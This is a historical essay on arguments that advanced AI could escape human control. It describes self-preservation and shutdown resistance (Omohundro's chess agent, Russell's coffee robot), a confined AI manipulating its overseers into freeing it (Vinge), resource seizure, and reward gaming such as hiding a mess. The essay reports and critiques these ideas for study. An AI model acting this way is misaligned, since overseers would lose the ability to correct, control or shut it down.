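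That last claim is mathematically possible. A civilisation that faces a 1 per cent risk of destruction every century has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand centuries, and its chances keep shrinking towards zero after that. If growth halves the risk each century, starting from 1 per cent, the chance of lasting forever is about 98 per cent. Moravec's argument therefore works only if the risk falls quickly, and building the machines adds a large new risk at the start. Most of his examples don't justify rushing either. The Sun will not expand for billions of years, although a lethal virus could come at any time.

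Moravec regarded intelligent machines as the children of human minds, and in a second book, *Robot* (1998), he expected them to share our goals and values. A reader who agrees with him may not consider it a catastrophe if machines replaced us. Bostrom's later definition of existential risk leaves room for this view, because it refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth rather than to human beings.

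### Vinge and the locked house

Vinge was a novelist and a mathematician at San Diego State University. His own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his first published attempt at the idea he called the Singularity. He set out the full case a decade later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to then speed up so much that existing ways of thinking about the future would no longer apply.

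Good had hoped for a machine docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge said such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He thought it might cause the physical extinction of the human race, but that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and he asked his audience to consider the different ways people treat animals.

The main alternative Vinge considered was confinement. By his account, the engineer Eric Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and posed a threat, but argued that people could use them safely by confining them, physically or with built-in rules, and examining what they produced. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have ten years to plan for every five minutes or so that passed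 for the masters. Vinge was sure that, after years of thought, the prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

This is a good argument against masters who take general advice. It is weaker against masters who ask only for answers they can check, such as proofs of theorems, because the prisoner has much less opportunity to influence them. But a machine restricted in that way would be less useful. Vinge made a similar objection to built-in rules, arguing that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable, so competitors would build one without them.

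Vinge rejected a ban. He argued that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so compelling that outlawing it would only ensure that someone else gained them first. Cade had made much the same argument about governments, and Vinge extended it to everyone. He concluded that the Singularity would come if it was possible at all.

He still thought people could influence how it began. He recommended more research on combining people with computers and networks, for example in human-machine teams at chess tournaments, in the hope that superhuman intelligence might grow out of human beings. He thought this might also be easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

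### Why no research field formed

Nobody could test these arguments by experiment, because no machine was capable enough to show whether it would resist its operators. When Michie described the state of the art in 1973, a robot at Stanford could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws. Computers that reasoned by formal logic could fail even at toy problems, such as using a blind robot hand to carry a red object from one place to another. The programmer had to spell out every fact that each action left unchanged, and the deductions became unmanageable. Burden and colleagues describe the ideas of this period as purely speculative, with neither the formal framework nor the observations needed to support such grand claims.

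AI had also disappointed its funders. Michie called language interpretation the "graveyard" of many well-financed machine translation projects. These projects had assumed that a program could translate a text without understanding what it was about. He illustrated the problem with a sentence about councilmen who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence". Here "they" means the councilmen, but if the ending becomes "they advocated revolution", "they" means the women. A program needs to know something about politics to tell the difference.

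In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill, in a government-backed review of British AI research, recommended moving money from building robots to biomedical and industrial applications. He was especially critical of Michie's work. His doubts about the value of building robots would have made it awkward to ask for money to study their dangers.

Some critics thought that machines would never think. Vinge described Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments for this view as widely respected, and conceded that if they were right, the Singularity might never happen. Experts who thought that thinking machines were possible disagreed widely about how far away they were. At a workshop in 1992, a minority judged the largest computers to be within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. The majority expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons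 did far more than people assumed, in which case the brain might be as much as ten billion times more powerful than those computers.

Other writers on computers and society had different concerns. DiMarco (2023) looks back at a book Gotlieb and Borodin wrote about fifty years earlier, which implicitly dismissed the possibility of a machine like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. They were not complacent, and refused to "take refuge" in the limitations of computers, but they expected computers to work mainly with people. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, the best-known critic within computing, condemned AI researchers for failing to question their impact on humanity. His concerns included how computers would affect people's image of themselves.

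The warnings also kept appearing in or alongside science fiction. Minsky published his as the epilogue to a story, and Vinge wrote novels. Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) features a program that gathers resources, protects itself and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Ryan anticipated arguments that philosophers would make decades later, but a scientist could hardly cite his novel as evidence. The association with science fiction lasted. In *Our Final Century*, a book about threats to human survival, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond the edge of "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture, as Burden and colleagues recount.

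Disbelief alone cannot explain the lack of research on safeguards, because many of the people best placed to judge did not share it. In his 1973 memo *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that AI would ultimately be able to do any intellectual task that humans can, and do it faster. But he thought policy could wait, Moravec wanted to press on with developing AI, and Vinge did not believe that anyone could stop its development. Researchers could accept the danger and hold any of these three views without starting a research programme on safeguards.

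Good had hoped for a thorough discussion by 1980, but it did not happen. In 1987 Mitchell Waldrop was still calling for a theory of "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine*, arguing that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it. Much of the discussion in the 1990s took place among enthusiasts on the extropians mailing list, though in 1996 the philosopher John Leslie published an estimate of the overall risk of human extinction.

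## The arguments are worked out in detail, 2000 to 2013

Before 2000, the case for fearing intelligent machines was scattered across lectures, novels and asides in technical papers. Over the next thirteen years, a few writers set it out in full as explicit premises that critics could dispute one at a time. Most of these writers worked outside mainstream AI research, and a panel of leading AI researchers that examined such fears in 2009 was sceptical.

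### Bill Joy and self-copying technology

In April 2000 the technology magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) wrote that his worry began in the autumn of 1998, when he ran into the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference. Kurzweil was arguing that people would become robots or merge with them.

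Joy thought robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) might prove more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He reasoned that a bomb goes off once, but the products of these technologies, such as engineered viruses or robots, could copy themselves and spread. A nuclear programme also needs rare materials and large plants, whereas the new technologies might need little more than knowledge, so a small group could cause a catastrophe. He drew on Moravec's view that intelligent robots would outcompete people. Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research into the most dangerous technologies.

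By July he had repeated the warning on CNN and at Aspen Institute forums, and Karin (2000), the director of an American supercomputing partnership, had published a reply. The essay made the danger better known but did little to explain why an intelligent machine would harm anyone, since a self-copying robot can spread dangerously, like a weed, whatever its goals.

### Why a machine's goals would not be humane by default

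Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher in his early twenties, rejected relinquishment and wanted to work on the machine's goals instead. He set out a plan for doing so in the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published by the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit he had helped to found.

Yudkowsky began by attacking the popular fear of a robot revolt. He asked readers to imagine punching an AI in the nose. A human would want to punch back, he argued, because evolution favoured people whom others were afraid to hit. An AI without that history might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. He thought evolution had also added selfishness in general to minds, so a machine would lack it unless someone put it there.

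But a machine would also lack concern for people unless someone built it in. Yudkowsky's example is a computer that controls a city's traffic and has learned only that congestion is bad and punctual arrivals are good. Even without any hostility towards pedestrians, it might start running them over to keep the cars moving, because its goals would give their lives no weight.

Yudkowsky also noticed that some subgoals would "pop up even if not designed", because they serve many ends. His examples included becoming more effective, surviving, and turning all the matter in the Solar System into computing hardware. This idea, instrumental convergence, became well known through papers published several years later. Yudkowsky did not think it a serious obstacle. He thought a machine whose main goal was human welfare would work out that dismantling the Solar System defeated that goal. In his view,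 it would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" to build a machine whose only ultimate goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. He also expected smaller mistakes of the same kind to appear in the laboratory first.

His confidence depended on the designers having already given the machine the right main goal. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in an academic book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) paid more attention to how well-meaning designers might fail. He retold a story, possibly apocryphal, about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the army's photographs and then failed in use. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. He argued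 that a machine trained to value smiling human faces could go wrong in the same way and fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky warned against reading human motives into machines. Old science fiction magazines showed insect-like monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would find women attractive. He applied the warning to optimists as well as pessimists. A superintelligence could bake enormous cheesecakes, but anyone who predicts that it will should also explain why it would want to. He thought a machine that neither loved nor hated people could still be a danger to them, because they are made of atoms it might use for something else.

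### The chess-playing robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to show that such behaviour would follow from almost any goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, where his main example was a chess-playing robot, according to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

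Suppose an agent's only goal is to win as many chess games as it can over the next year. It plays ten games a day and wins six. Its owners plan to switch it off after 100 days, when it will have won 600 games. If it ran all year, it would win 2,190. Suppose it finds a way to disable the switch, but if the attempt fails, its owners will turn it off at once and it will win nothing. Trying increases its expected wins if the chance of success is above about 27 per cent (600 divided by 2,190). An agent can therefore have a reason to resist being switched off even if it places no value on its own survival.

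Extra processors would also help the agent win more chess games. Taking them from a hospital would work as well as buying them, unless something in its goals counted against theft. Omohundro compared such an agent to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

The agent also has a reason to protect its goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's site, points out that a chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well as chess, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allowed for some exceptions. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let its rivals know, to deter them from attacking.

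Omohundro doubted that engineers could stop such a system from improving itself. If they barred it from editing its own code, it might build a second program to do the forbidden work. This argument conflicts with his point about protecting goals, since an agent that rewrites itself risks producing a successor with different goals. Omohundro saw this danger and expected the agent to study itself very carefully before making changes. Salib, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that an AI would have much the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear AI.

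### What the argument assumes

The chess agent resists its owners only if it meets four conditions. Its goal has to extend beyond the current game, or it would lose nothing by being switched off afterwards. It needs a model of the world that includes the switch, the owners and itself. It has to compare plans by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. And its goal must give little or no weight to what the owners want.

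Omohundro defended the third assumption with a theorem from economics that an agent whose choices do not fit a consistent ranking of outcomes can be led to give up resources for nothing. He gave the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If that person pays $100 for each move to a preferred city, three moves bring them back to where they started, $300 poorer. Competitors have an incentive to exploit such weaknesses. Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine would look for its own weaknesses and remove them in advance, provided this did not take too many resources.

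The theorem supports less than he needed. An agent can have perfectly consistent preferences and still prefer stopping when its owners press the button to winning any number of chess games. Consistency affects how an agent pursues its goals but doesn't determine what they are. Bostrom later noted that even the case for consistency is limited, because a slightly inconsistent agent may lose little if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit it.

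The second assumption is false for real chess programs. They search through legal moves, and disabling a switch is not one. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside that search. That is true of ordinary chess programs, however fast they run, and Omohundro overstated his case when he told the Memphis audience that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on the same design. The objection is weaker against a general-purpose agent that can read its owners' email and operate other computers.

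Others object to the comparison with living things. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that evolution gave organisms a drive to survive, whereas people set an AI's goals and can make them conditional. Neither Yudkowsky nor Omohundro relied on an evolved survival instinct, so the point about evolution does not counter their arguments. The point about conditional goals is a fair challenge, and its strength depends on whether engineers can reliably build a goal that includes accepting correction. Omohundro thought they would have to do so deliberately.

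Omohundro had expected people to agree with his argument and start designing safeguards. His nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it, but Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled audience members standing up, red in the face, to shout at him.

### Intelligence without wisdom

Shane Legg, who worked closer to the technical side of AI, defined intelligence in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave a formula for it. The formula takes an agent's expected reward in every environment that a computer program could describe, multiplies each by a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, and adds up the results. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. If the shortest program is 10 bits long, the weight is 1/1,024, and at 20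 bits it falls to about one in a million. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

The formula doesn't require an agent to be kind. Legg concluded that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that people should prepare carefully for it. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, which set out to build general intelligence. The following year he told an interviewer for the online forum LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anyone had a good estimate.

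*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the orthogonality thesis, the general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. He argued that an agent could plan superbly without grasping moral truths or being moved by them, so even a highly intelligent being might sacrifice people for the sake of counting grains of sand. He borrowed Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday, and who may be irrational but could still be a brilliant planner.

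The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't show that the machines people build will have strange goals. Bostrom added in a footnote that giving a superintelligence any particular goal might be hard in practice, but he thought a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build in than respect for human welfare.

Bostrom's second thesis was instrumental convergence, and he credited Omohundro with the underlying idea. But he disliked the word "drive", observing that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, yet nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He listed five intermediate goals that would help agents with a wide range of final goals, and discussed cases in which each would not. The table applies these goals to the chess agent.

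| Intermediate goal | How it would help the chess agent | When it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The agent can win only while it is running | A copy with the same goal can play instead |
| Keeping its final goal | If it came to prefer checkers, it would win less chess | Changing the goal would earn the trust of others |
| Greater intelligence | It would play better | Good advice is available more cheaply |
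| Better technology | It could run faster on the same hardware | Development costs more than it returns |
| More resources | It could use more processors and electricity | Rivals already hold the resources |

Another exception arises when two AIs share a goal. As LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* notes, the less capable one might then serve that goal best by destroying itself and leaving the more capable one to pursue it.

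An agent with a modest goal won't necessarily behave modestly. Bostrom described an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check the count, because each test makes it very slightly more certain that there are 32. It would stop if testing meant giving up anything it cared about. His reasoning about unlimited expansion applies best to an agent that has no serious rivals and can get resources very easily, and he acknowledged that competition between superintelligent agents could complicate it in ways nobody fully understood.

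He also concluded that people could watch a machine behave well for years without learning whether its goals were safe. A machine whose goal was to calculate pi might help people as long as doing so let it calculate more digits. If it later found that it could calculate more by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once.

### Chalmers's premises

These arguments matter little unless machines become far more capable than people. In his 2010 analysis of the singularity, Chalmers broke the question of whether they will into separate premises. He used "AI" for machines of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

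1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades of it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades of it.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries.

Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A defeater could be a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers could therefore accept the whole argument without predicting a singularity.

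He gave two main reasons for accepting the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to imitate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without a plan, so deliberate designers should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. If they write it as software, they can improve the software. But parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, and that method doesn't let them raise the level at will. A copy of a human brain might have the same limitation, though it could run faster.

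The third premise requires that each gain in intelligence bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. It fails if returns diminish, as in the earlier example where each machine improves on the last but none scores above 120. Chalmers took this possibility seriously, and also the possibility that machines would improve at some tasks but not at design. He judged that the main obstacles were likely to be motivation rather than capacity.

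In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length online how fast AI would improve. Hanson thought that progress would come from many small innovations shared across the economy, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought that a single system could get far ahead by improving its own design. The answer affects the risk, because gradual progress in many places leaves more time to notice mistakes and more rivals to hold back a dangerous machine.

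Chalmers left the question of values more open than Bostrom did. A superintelligence could have any goal if the philosopher David Hume was right that reason alone does not set our goals, but more intelligent machines might also behave better if Immanuel Kant was right that rationality brings morality. Chalmers advised building good values into the machines and developing the first ones inside simulated worlds. He conceded that people would learn nothing from a perfectly sealed simulation, and that looking inside would expose them to the kind of influence Vinge had described.

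### The AI researchers' answer at Asilomar

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, examined the fears. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell, leading figures in machine learning, Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind a prize-winning driverless car, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. The panel's brief, which cited Good and Vinge, was to respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines. After months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

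Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on precautions for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, played down the comparison with their own meeting there on AI. The biologists had faced sudden advances and a moratorium on their work, whereas AI had progressed steadily, at a pace AI scientists openly called somewhat disappointing.

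The interim report describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term problems. But the panel wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some members asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. The panel took misuse more seriously, warning that criminals or hostile governments might one day use AI to study people over long periods and then act against them in secret.

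The report gives few reasons for its scepticism about loss of control. Slow progress was a good reason to doubt that superintelligence was near, but it is little evidence of whether one would be safe. The report mentions Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but does not discuss Omohundro's argument or Yudkowsky's. Horvitz told The New York Times, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that "technologists are replacing religion".

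The panel was not unanimous. David McAllester, who chaired the group on control, said on the blog Computational Complexity that the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually.

Selman later wrote, in his slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. Five years after the panel, he reported, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear.

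## The concern gains famous supporters, funding and critics, 2014 to 2022

Between 2014 and 2022, the people who feared losing control of AI won over some of the world's most famous scientists and businessmen, and received hundreds of millions of dollars from donors. They also organised statements that many AI researchers signed, but the wording was broad enough for people who didn't share the fear to sign.

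### A book and a newspaper article

Bostrom brought the arguments of the previous decade together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He added a claim about speed to the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. If one project's machine improved quickly enough, it could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody could stop it from shaping the future. He also gave the name "perverse instantiation" to the kind of failure that Wiener had illustrated with the monkey's paw.

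Bostrom wanted researchers to work out how to control a superintelligence before anyone made one, but he did not ask anyone to stop building AI. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised his book, and Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have helped attract the research funding that followed.

Two months before the book came out, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek joined Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, in asking "are we taking AI seriously enough?" in the British newspaper The Independent. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that such a machine could keep improving its own design, as Good had realised in 1965. They compared the lack of preparation for AI to hearing that aliens would arrive in a few decades and only promising to leave the lights on.

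Much like Turing's 1951 talk, the article explains how machines might surpass people but says little about why their goals would differ from people's. It calls for research and criticises how little was being done outside four nonprofit institutes. One was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on its advisory board (Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014), but the biographies beneath the article did not mention this.

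### What the 2015 letter left out

Another of the four was the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded in 2014. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Puerto Rico for a private conference, with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a three-hour session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom and Musk spoke at it, as did Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. Other sessions dealt with nearer-term problems. The organisers asked, for example, what would happen to carmakers if driverless cars halved America's 32,000 annual road deaths but the companies faced 16,000 lawsuits.

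The Future of Life Institute then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total later passed 11,000. The signatories asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction or superintelligence. They described a "broad consensus" only that AI research was progressing steadily and would probably affect society more.

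People with very different expectations could therefore sign the letter. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did, along with DeepMind's three founders and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. So did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who both publicly rejected the idea that superintelligent machines threatened humanity. A longer document attached to the letter did discuss possibly losing control of superintelligent systems, alongside jobs, law and computer security. When Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published this document under the letter's title, they objected to people calling their agenda "anti-AI".

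Musk gave the institute $10 million within days. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". This was true if "safety" covered everything from software bugs to extinction. In July, Fortune (2015) introduced the grants funded by his gift by reporting that Hawking, Gates and Musk all feared AI could lead to disasters. Readers who knew of the letter could easily have concluded that thousands of researchers shared this fear, but the signatures are not evidence of that.

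Two years later the institute held a sequel at Asilomar, which CSER (2017) described as a meeting of "AI leaders". The organisers published 23 principles, keeping only those supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants who voted on them. This time the principles included existential risk. Under one of them, such risks required planning and mitigation efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", so a researcher who put the probability of catastrophe at almost zero could accept it while doing very little. Under others, machines that improve themselves should be strictly controlled, and developers should avoid racing one another at the expense of safety.

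### Who paid

The Future of Life Institute gave Musk's money to researchers. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that the institute had chosen 37 teams to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied $1,186,000 of this and soon became the field's largest donor. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, put its grants for reducing AI risk at $330 million by 2023.

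The table lists some of the largest or best-known payments, drawn from Campos and Schiff, *Timeline of AI safety* and Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*.

| Year | Source of the money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and others | OpenAI | $1 billion, pledged |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
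| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million over five years |
| 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried's companies FTX and Alameda Research | Anthropic | $500 million, as an investment |

Some of the money paid for research that people could support without believing AI might cause extinction. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others described how a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it because its reward depended on seeing no mess. Researchers could already study such failures in small programs. Campos and Schiff credit this kind of experimental work with bringing AI safety into mainstream academia.

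Some founders of the companies that did most to advance AI said they feared it. Legg had called AI his "number 1 risk" a year after co-founding DeepMind. Yudkowsky had introduced him and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to Thiel, who was then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute and became DeepMind's first investor. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December he and Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit to build general AI for everyone's benefit. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI staff started Anthropic, with safety as its stated purpose.

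Their reasoning resembled Vinge's argument against a ban. They thought that if someone was going to build the technology anyway, it should be people who worried about it. Critics could reply that each new laboratory gave the others another reason to hurry. Campos and Schiff describe a similar dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some people who feared AI said the grant had sped up dangerous research. Its defenders answered that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant might at least have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety.

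It is hard to know how far the founders' fears also served as advertising. Legg and Altman voiced theirs before their companies had much to sell, which counts against the idea that they made the fears up for publicity. But a sincere belief that AI is powerful enough to end the world can also help attract investors.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel and by then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the most famous objection. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He saw no realistic path from the software of the time to an evil superintelligence, and thought lost jobs were a more pressing problem. This is a reasonable argument against designing detailed safeguards for machines that nobody can yet describe.

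Etzioni, too, argued partly that superintelligence was far off. In 2016 he asked fellows of AAAI when it would arrive, and 92.5 per cent of the 80 who replied said in more than 25 years or never. He published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline denying that experts thought superintelligent AI was a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered that he had not asked whether it would be dangerous. Etzioni's better argument was that intelligence is different from autonomy, since a program can play brilliant chess without being able to decide to do anything else. This argument is less reassuring now that companies sell agents that work for hours on their own.

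In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that machines would lack the urge to dominate, which comes from evolution. This objection did not depend on when advanced AI would arrive. In an online debate, Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It would have the same reason as Omohundro's chess agent to stop people from switching it off. LeCun answered that engineers would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine open-ended goals without safeguards, and that they could add more safeguards as problems appeared. By this point the two men disagreed mainly about whether people would notice a bad goal in time to correct it.

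### Russell's proposal

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell asked AI researchers to stop building machines around fixed objectives. He proposed machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. In reply to Ng, he wrote that a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

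Simply rewarding a machine for accepting shutdown does not work well, according to an analysis by Nate Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Burden and colleagues summarise. The machine resists if the reward is too low, and tries to make people switch it off if the reward is too high. Making the machine indifferent to shutdown can lead it to take large risks.

Russell's alternative relies on the machine being uncertain about what its owner wants. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. It believes the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If it first tells her the plan and lets her switch it off, she will do so in the 40 per cent of cases in which she would dislike the hotel. In the other 60 per cent the booking is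 worth 30 on average, so letting her decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 30, or 18, which is better than booking without asking.

The advantage disappears if the robot is already certain what Harriet wants, and shrinks if she makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly at random a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 18 − 26*e*, and the robot does better by ignoring her once *e* exceeds about 0.31. A machine may therefore still have a reason to disable the switch if it calculates that its owner often chooses wrongly. Russell devoted a chapter to related difficulties, including that people act foolishly and want different things.

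### Harms already happening

Other critics wanted the attention to go to harm that AI was already causing. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Researchers could see this problem without a theory of superintelligence, and they could measure whether companies had fixed it.

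That doesn't show that worry about extinction took anything away from such work. Campos and Schiff write that the AI ethics movement, which focused on bias, transparency and inequality, had "unusual success" in attracting policy attention, and that most government and corporate documents on AI strategy had large sections on ethics. The evidence for a trade-off is stronger within companies. Lazar and Nelson observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that big AI firms were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. But both changes could have had a common cause, such as a wish to save money on work that restricted current products.

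### A few donors and one community

In 2024 the online journal *First Monday* published two papers that traced the concern's success to the people and money behind it. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy examined online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argued that these belonged to a single community whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, take career advice from a related charity, win a grant from a related donor and join an AI company or policy institute, where the student's opinion would look like that of another independent expert.

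Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven movements, among them transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced them to twentieth-century eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that they drew on the writings of leading figures, press investigations of funding and histories of eugenics. They argued that the same ideas lie behind the hope that general AI will bring utopia and the fear that it will bring extinction, and that talk of "safety" lets companies avoid responsibility for the harm their products do. They wanted engineers to build systems with a defined purpose, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

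According to Globaia's summary of the paper, people associated with these movements provided most of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year or so, as well as the more than $1.6 million that Thiel gave to Yudkowsky's institute. Tallinn helped to found both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, backed DeepMind early on and paid for the Puerto Rico conference. When Bankman-Fried's companies collapsed in November 2022, his charitable fund closed, leaving the future of many AI safety projects uncertain.

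Replying in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they seldom notice, including that AI will shape the future more than almost anything else. But people with the same assumptions can reach opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, whereas the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also points out that every social movement raises money and courts influential people.

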